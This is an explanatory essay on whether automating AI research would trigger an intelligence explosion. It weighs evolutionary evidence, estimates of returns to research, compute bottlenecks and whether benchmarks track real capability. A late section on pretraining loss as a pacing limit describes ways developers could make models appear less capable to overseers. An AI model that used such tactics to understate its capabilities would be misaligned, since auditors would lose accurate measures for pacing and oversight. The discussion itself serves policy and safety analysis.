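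Better evidence for diminishing returns is that they also appear outside bacteria. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito, 2018) reports the pattern in a species of yeast and shows that a power-law model predicts how quickly a variety of species adapt. In his doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) found the same kind of curve in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. These programs share no chemistry with bacteria, so the pattern may be a general feature of evolving systems.

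The experiment also tests, on a small scale, what happens when the process of improvement itself improves. Some populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which gave them more chances to find useful mutations. Their fitness rose faster, as the model had predicted, but there was no runaway growth. *Am I Stronger Yet?* similarly argues that selection can act on mutation rates and on how animals choose mates, yet this feedback has never produced a "biological singularity" in evolution as a whole. Yudkowsky would reply that these are small adjustments to a process that remains blind, and the experiment does not show whether a larger change would have a different effect.

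Lenski's group was studying adaptation and drew no conclusions about AI. Natural selection produced a curve that slowed down in the group's bacteria, but one that sped up in hominin brains. The bacteria lived in a constant environment, and the researchers measured the quantity that selection was raising. Hominins lived in changing environments, partly of their own making, and the value of brain size to them changed. A forecaster who wants a base rate from evolution has to decide which case AI development resembles, using evidence from outside evolution.

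### What survivors can learn from their own history

Counting how often intelligence has evolved is no easier, because anyone who does the counting has to belong to a species that evolved it. Intelligent observers will find that intelligence arose on their own planet whether it arises on most suitable planets or on one in a trillion. Only one of Earth's millions of species has built a technological civilisation, which suggests that such jumps are extremely rare, but this selection effect makes it hard to infer a rate from that count.

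The same problem affects an argument in the other direction. Am I Stronger Yet? points out that in billions of years, no self-reinforcing process on Earth has spiralled completely out of control. But if one had destroyed the conditions for life, nobody would be here to observe it, so any observers would see a clean record whether such disasters were common or rare.

In 2012 Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed what the timing of evolution can still reveal. Yudkowsky explains the main result with an example about picking locks. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, but every lock takes longer than that on average, some ten hours and others a hundred, so hardly anyone succeeds. The few who do were lucky with every lock. On average, they spent about an hour on each lock, however hard it was, so their times reveal almost nothing about which locks were hardest.

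By the same reasoning, if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly through the history of the planets where it appears. On Earth, the origin of life and the origin of multicellular organisms could be such steps. The path from an ape-like ancestor to humans is too short to be one, because with five unlikely steps in four billion years, the chance that any particular one took five million years or less is under 1%. Early evolution could therefore have been enormously harder than our existence suggests, but the last stretch was probably not much harder than it looks.

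This preserves part of Yudkowsky's argument, since he relies specifically on the hominin record. But the result depends on contested assumptions about how to reason from our own existence. Also, a step that was nearly impossible for evolution need not be hard for an engineer. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because half a wheel is of little use to an animal, but people can design a whole wheel before they build one.

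### What carries over to AI

Bacteria, yeast and self-copying programs have all continued to improve at a slowing rate, without a visible ceiling. This is a reason to expect a similar pattern in AI research as long as the methods and the goal stay the same. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI takes over the research, because the process of improvement changed only slightly in these experiments.

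The way gradual causes produce abrupt effects in evolution should also carry over to AI. The arithmetic of copying a skill is the same for an ape and a machine. In Lenski's experiment, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the liquid from the beginning, and the others did not. An AI could cross a similar threshold, but neither case provides a way to predict where the thresholds are.

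The speed of evolution can't be used to predict the speed of an AI takeoff. A human generation is about 48,000 times as long as a generation of the bacteria in Lenski's flasks, so even biology has no standard pace. A genetic improvement with a 3% advantage would take about 17,500 years to spread through half a million people, whereas a company can copy better software to all its computers almost at once.

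Yudkowsky makes a more modest comparison. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so he expects each stage to be easier for them. Since evolution went from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* quickly, he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. But he admits that both stages could be easier for engineers and still take them equally long. The comparison also assumes that AI passes through the same stages as our ancestors. If AI acquires abilities in a different order, the time evolution took between two stages is a poor guide to the time AI will take. Yudkowsky remarked in 2021 that primates were not already writing code when they began to think deeply, whereas AI learned to write code first.

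## How fast returns to AI research diminish

The pace of evolution doesn't carry over to AI, so the most relevant evidence on diminishing returns comes from AI research itself. Researchers have tried to measure how much harder each improvement in AI software is to find than the last, and how much extra research each improvement makes possible. Self-improvement accelerates if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

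### The threshold

Most estimates start from an equation by the growth economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. As before, β measures how steeply returns fall, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

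Suppose AI takes over all the research while the stock of computing power, C, stays fixed. The number of AI researchers then grows in proportion to software efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Growth accelerates if

r = λ/β > 1

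This ratio is the returns to research, r. It also equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.75, r is 1.5, and each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. If λ is only 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% more time. The table starts both cases with a doubling that takes one month:

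| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| 5th | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 10th | 0.21 | 1.87 |
| All ten | 5.2 | 13.9 |

Even if growth slows, software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in fourteen months. In this model, an r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration but still allows a year or so of extremely rapid progress. The speed depends on how long the first doubling takes. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest a ballpark figure of a month or two, because they expect AI researchers to far outnumber human ones soon after full automation.

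Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of that workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. They assume that an AI as good as an expert costs about as much to run as today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought, which would make the initial workforce far smaller.

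Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers take two months and double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. The threshold is the point at which each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

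People can estimate r before AI takes over. If research and efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research

If the number of researchers doubles every twelve months and efficiency doubles every eight, r is 1.5. Applying that value to self-improving AI assumes that returns stay the same when AI takes over the research and the pace increases. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have mostly tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year.

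### Published estimates

Later work builds on *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software. They measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. According to Forethought, Epoch's central estimates of r were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true.

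Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models because they expect automated researchers to be built on them. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved in less than four. Part of the fall in running costs came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of six months for software efficiency. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

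Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates and adds his own. Karthik Tadepalli is a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute. His list includes work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the number of people publishing in a field as their measure of research:

| Estimate | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
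| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, with chess the main exception, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Eth and Davidson reasonably consider the chess estimate less relevant to leading AI systems than the one for computer vision, but they also consider the estimates for three other fields less relevant, and those mostly support their conclusion.

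Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill are right. Across three fields, the central values average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Estimates of r are therefore not enough to predict the pace, which also depends on the difference between λ and β.

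### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as research input. Tadepalli reports that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If the computing power used in experiments is counted as research input, growth is faster, at about 3.2-fold a year.

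Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, is the source of the 4.5-month doubling time, which amounts to about sixfold growth a year. At the other extreme, a team led by Hans Gundlach looked for gains in training that would have been just as large with little computing power, and found growth of only about 9% a year. Combining these figures gives the following values of r:

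| Efficiency measure (growth per year) | Staff at leading companies | Staff plus experiments | Research staff across the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on scale (1.09-fold) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 (2.7-fold) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Running language models on a science test (3.2-fold) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (6.3-fold) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

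The figures cover different periods, so no single cell is a serious estimate. But even if everyone accepts Jones's equation, the choice of inputs can move r from far below 1 to far above it.

No column is obviously correct. Companies use ideas from universities and from one another, so counting only their own staff leaves out some of the research behind their progress. Counting everyone in the sector includes many people whose work has little to do with the best models. The wider group has grown more slowly, so including more of it raises r.

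The choice of efficiency measure also matters because the derivation depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Runtime efficiency determines that number, whereas better training efficiency leads to more capable AI instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues show that the same threshold applies if research output rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could also lead these estimates to understate what more capable AI would contribute to research, since one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

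### Naam's weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about self-improvement. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he writes that current data suggest the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

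Some of the gap arises because Naam measures something different. The estimates of r describe what happens after AI has taken over all the research. Naam uses OpenAI's data about its own work and argues, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. The feedback loop can be weak today even if r is above 1, because improving the software speeds up only the part of the work that AI does.

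However, Naam also doubts that full automation would be enough. He argues that because of diminishing returns, each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last. A later post of his adds that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which corresponds to a low λ in Jones's equation. With β at 0.5, a λ below 0.5 would prevent acceleration.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which nine economists calculate the loop's strength from its links, such as the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. Two of the nine, the METR researchers who could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, call that link the most uncertain and their estimates "very loose". Chan and colleagues cite the same paper when they write that AI has not yet raised research productivity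 enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Because the estimates are so loose, the model can support either reading, and Naam's factor of five to ten is best taken as a judgement about the links rather than a measurement.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Every estimate in the earlier table already allows for this, and rising costs alone don't show that ideas are getting harder to find faster than the AI workforce would grow. Spending also includes computing power, so part of the increase may come from larger experiments.

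### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The derivation of r leaves out experiments. Researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers rises a million-fold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers could be left waiting to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by designing more informative experiments. Below 1, each input eventually becomes useless without more of the other. The table assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important, then multiplies labour by a million:

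| σ | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 250,000-fold |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the threshold for each case. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research. Ho and Whitfill put computing power at about two thirds of research spending. If γ equals that share, r would have to be above 3, higher than any central estimate in the earlier table. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

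To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations of staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of computing power and labour changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a falling price by buying much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

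Useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models, so Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing the amount of computing power with the number of near-full-scale experiments it could run. Computing power had become cheaper, but the price of one of these experiments had risen faster than wages. The companies had still spent a falling share of their money on labour, as one would expect if they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

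We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It probably also pushes that estimate towards zero. If research computing rises in step with training, the size of the training runs explains most of the change in computing power per employee and leaves little for prices to explain. But if the first version were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

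The underlying question is whether better software lets researchers run a greater number of useful experiments. Eth and Davidson think it can, because past algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. But a better algorithm also raises the capability of the largest model that the same chips can train. If an experiment has to be close to that scale to be informative, it still uses the same share of the chips, and researchers cannot run any more of them. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If AI gets steadily better at this, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same chips.

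Waiting for training runs also limits the speed of progress. A leading run can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not make it finish sooner. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows. Ord's argument about generation times applies here, since a minimum length for each round of improvement limits the acceleration even when r is well above 1.

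### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats more copies of an AI as a substitute for a better AI. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of a unit of computing power on tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

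In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit total research. With his preferred value for how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would multiply total research by at most about six, even if it did them instantly. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and total AI labour does not grow.

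Tadepalli then gives each kind of progress its own version of r:

returns on efficiency = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research

returns on capability = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research]

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Both returns have to be above 1. In the capability formula, a lower σ makes the condition harder to meet, because a shortage of work on the tasks humans still do holds back research more.

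His estimate of efficiency growth combines four sources, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Dividing that growth by the growth in company staff gives returns on efficiency of 1.07, just above the threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Measuring capability takes more steps because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then uses METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how research time is spread across tasks of different lengths, and calculates that each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives an estimate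 of 3.45 for returns on capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

This margin may be smaller than it looks, because the spread of research time comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months. Using the tasks longer than one hour instead would lower the estimated returns on capability to about 1.4.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

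The model leaves out the computing power used in experiments, so it can't be used to answer the bottleneck objection. It also leaves out some routes to faster progress. Tadepalli assumes that people will always do some of the tasks, and he treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best human as only an efficiency gain. Forecasters who expect full automation within a few years would need a different model.

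### Feedback from outside software

An r below 1 for software would not necessarily prevent an explosion, because software research interacts with other fields and the wider economy. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software might help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Together, these feedback loops can outweigh steep diminishing returns within each field.

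In one of their simulations, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still reaches infinity within six years. They also find that this can happen even while there are tasks AI cannot yet do, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

Sceptics who rely on fixed computing power therefore have to explain why it would stay fixed. But the wider loop passes through laboratories, chip factories and power stations, which take much longer to change than software. The simulated date also depends on the strength the economists chose for each link. The result supports the claim that software estimates of r can understate the feedback more strongly than it supports a forecast of dramatic change within six years.

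### Whether efficiency gains measure research

All of these calculations assume that past gains in efficiency came from research. If the gains came from something else that grew over the same years, estimates of r based on them could be far too high.

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Chan and colleagues point out that some innovations, including the transformer, help much more at large scale than at small scale. As developers built larger models, these innovations looked more valuable even though nobody had improved them. To measure this effect, Gundlach's team retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 that would have been the same at any scale.

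Using only the 2.6-fold gain would probably be too pessimistic, because developers already have large amounts of computing power and AI researchers could still find new methods that help at today's scale. However, part of the past rate of improvement came from growing computing power, and that part would disappear if computing power stayed fixed. The right figure for a software-only explosion is likely to be between these two, but that range is very wide.

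*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates software from computing power differently. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which software contributed 0.30 units of progress a year and computing power 0.27. By this measure, a little over half of recent progress came from software. But "software" in this debate usually covers everything except hardware. Eth and Davidson, for example, include algorithms, model design and methods for obtaining good training data.

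Data is therefore another possible source of the gains. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design. This matters for r because the supply of data may not grow with the number of AI researchers. If developers made progress by paying experts to write examples or by collecting more text from the internet, a million AI researchers could not simply repeat the process. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028.

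AI can also produce data, especially where a computer can check the answers. Models already learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, and an AI working on AI research could test whether a change helped. Progress in a field such as biology may still depend on slow and expensive results from the physical world. So even if most past gains came from data, a software explosion could make AI advance much further in some subjects than in others.

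Other errors push r in the opposite direction. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, including better ways for models to use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped performance in a particular area as much as using at least five times the computing power for training. Nobody has measured these gains together with those from training and running models, so it is unclear whether the omissions matter more than the hidden contributions of data and scale.

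### What would narrow the range

To separate some of these influences, researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new data, using the same amount of computing power each time. Comparing the results would show how much of the gain came from data and how much from design. Repeating the comparison at several sizes, as Gundlach's team did for individual innovations, would show how much of the gain depends on scale.

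To test whether computing power is a bottleneck, an AI company could randomly assign different computing budgets to comparable research teams and compare their progress. If teams with a tenth of the computing power find nearly as many useful improvements, labour can substitute for experiments. The company would then have to test those improvements in a much larger training run, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Only a few companies could afford that test, and results from human teams might not apply to AI systems doing research.

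Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Chan and colleagues ask for figures on how companies split research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Tadepalli thinks better data on the efficiency of leading models would be the most valuable, because the best estimate of running costs he could find covers only a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half.

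## Whether the measured curves track real capability

The estimates of returns to AI research all rely on some measure of progress, usually a test score or the cost of reaching one. Developers work hard to do well on these measures. If test scores rise faster than the abilities people care about, the growth curves are too steep, and so is any forecast that extends them.

### Reed's argument

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) does not dispute that AI could take over AI research, but argues that superintelligence in every field would not quickly follow, because an isolated AI would have no way to practise most of what people do.

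Reed thinks AI systems get good at the things they practise, rather than building up a single general ability that carries over to everything else. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was far from able to practise law. Companies also improve their models piecemeal. At Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments for AI, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. If skills spread easily from task to task, Reed would expect companies to have shown this by now.

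Most of the data for such practice do not exist. Programming is an exception, because code is text and the internet has an enormous amount of it. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Many people expect automated researchers to make models learn more from each example, but that does not help where there are no examples.

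Reed gives two reasons why simulations could not fill the gap. First, an AI in a data centre cannot tell whether simulated practice has improved a real skill unless it can try the skill out in the real world. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until they choose, an idea Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed also gives an example of his own. He spends weeks planning his strategy for the board game *Twilight Imperium*, but about five minutes into a twelve-hour game the plan no longer matches what is happening.

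He concludes that isolated AI researchers would raise their test scores without gaining much ability outside the laboratory. Progress in most fields would then depend on how quickly companies deployed AI in the economy and collected data from its use.

One objection is that a good enough learner could learn a job after starting it, as people do. Reed answers that researchers need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method is best. But a method can prove useful far beyond the problems people tested it on, as the transformer did after its first tests in translation.

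Another objection is that AI companies are not isolated. A commenter on the post expects them to start in industries where deployment is easy and collect training data there. Reed himself suggests that a company could build factories and record its workers. His argument therefore counts more against a takeoff inside a sealed data centre than against rapid progress by companies with many customers. He calls part of it a guess and tells readers to discount it because he would like it to be true.

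### Passing tests and getting work accepted

Reed supports his argument with a result about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Automated tests grade each solution, but according to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass.

The figure comes from an experiment in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, which companies had released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore scored the AI models relative to that 68%, so that an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI solutions that passed the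 tests was about 50%. The rejected solutions had untidy code, broke other parts of the software, or did not fix the problem.

For a growth curve, the size of the gap between measured and real ability matters less than whether it is widening. If a measure always overstates real ability by a factor of two, and both double every seven months, the real curve is seven months behind the measured one and just as steep. But if the measure doubles every seven months and real ability every ten, after five years the measure has grown 380-fold and real ability only 64-fold.

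The experiment provides only weak evidence that the gap is widening. Newer models did better both on the tests and with the maintainers, but their acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Reed concludes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising acceptance rates, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

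The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the models, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a solution after a reviewer objects. The researchers thought better prompting might fix many of the faults. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI found that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seemed uncommon in the maintainers' experiment, where a review of failed solutions to 27 problems found a valid one for only one problem.

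### A time horizon that goes to infinity

METR's time horizon looks closer to real work than a percentage score because it is measured in hours of human labour. Ord points out that it is somewhat like the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. Such a measure can go to infinity while the system merely becomes reliable.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose that an AI makes h mistakes an hour on average, at random, and that any mistake ruins the task. Then

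chance of completing a task of T hours = e^(−hT)

time horizon = 0.69/h

The second formula follows from the first because METR sets the horizon at a 50% chance of success. Now suppose that the AI starts with one mistake an hour, and that developers reduce this by 0.1 every month:

| Month | Mistakes per hour | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 hours | 37% |
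| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 hours | 61% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 90% |
| 9.9 | 0.01 | 69 hours | 99% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The time horizon follows a hyperbola exactly, with p = 2 in the growth equation. At month ten, the AI only stops making mistakes on one kind of task, though someone who saw only that column might forecast an intelligence explosion. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how people measure something. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was not real.

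He also explains when a change of measure matters. If each of two measures grows without limit whenever the other does, either both reach infinity on the same date or neither does. This condition holds for an ability and its logarithm, but not for the time horizon and the success rate, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

An AI with an infinite time horizon would complete tasks of any length without error, provided they were the kinds of task in METR's collection, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. Ord notes that such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computing power. METR could not observe an infinite horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and it warns against using the current collection to estimate anything longer.

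The recorded growth is still real progress. In the simple model, the error rate must halve every seven months for the horizon to double every seven months, and companies would need AI that works reliably over long periods to automate research. The problem with extending the curve is that a rising horizon shows AI becoming more dependable at the tasks METR tests, but not gaining the abilities those tests leave out. Ord also doubts that growth in such a measure would make each round of self-improvement much shorter, since it measures how long an AI can work, not how fast.

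### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training, predicts unseen text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the token that came next)

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

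In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use loss to compare models and to set limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI better. Loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not top out as quickly as most benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of unseen text from its own code. Private text is less likely than a public test to have leaked into the training data.

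Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how some of OpenAI's models compare on an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks:

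| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 is weaker than o1 or o3 but has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first. Kaplan thinks a low loss usually means that a model is at least fairly capable, but that a higher loss does not show that a model is weak.

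Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Later training made models much more capable during that period, so a forecaster who relied on the loss curve would have wrongly concluded that AI had stalled, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Reed.

It is hard to predict which abilities will follow from a change in loss. A meta-analysis found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with loss in only 39% of cases. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

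Each company measures loss on its own text and divides that text into tokens with its own tokenizer, so one company's losses cannot be compared with another's. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its curve may not correct for this. He also reports Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little unseen text to test on.

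Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect predictor could not foresee every word, so the loss curve has to flatten eventually. It may flatten because text is unpredictable rather than because of a limit on what AI can do.

### How companies could game a limit on loss

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies, which compete to raise benchmark scores, would want their losses to look worse under a limit on loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, says developers could change how quickly the model's learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. A company that wanted to look worse on a capability index would have to sell a weaker model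 or lie about its results, and auditors could catch a lie more easily.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of loss failing to track capability. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. It might also be unclear what counts as a trick, for instance if a company had begun training its models to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and his co-authors still support a limit on loss as one measure among several, because they think people would notice the worst abuses and could then improve the rules.

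Kaplan's third drawback applies even if everyone is honest. Companies that reached the limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Outsiders could then infer even less about ability from loss than they can now, because the limit would have changed how companies build AI. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and it would affect future losses but not the curves OpenAI and Anthropic have already published.

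### Proofs, and measures that rise together

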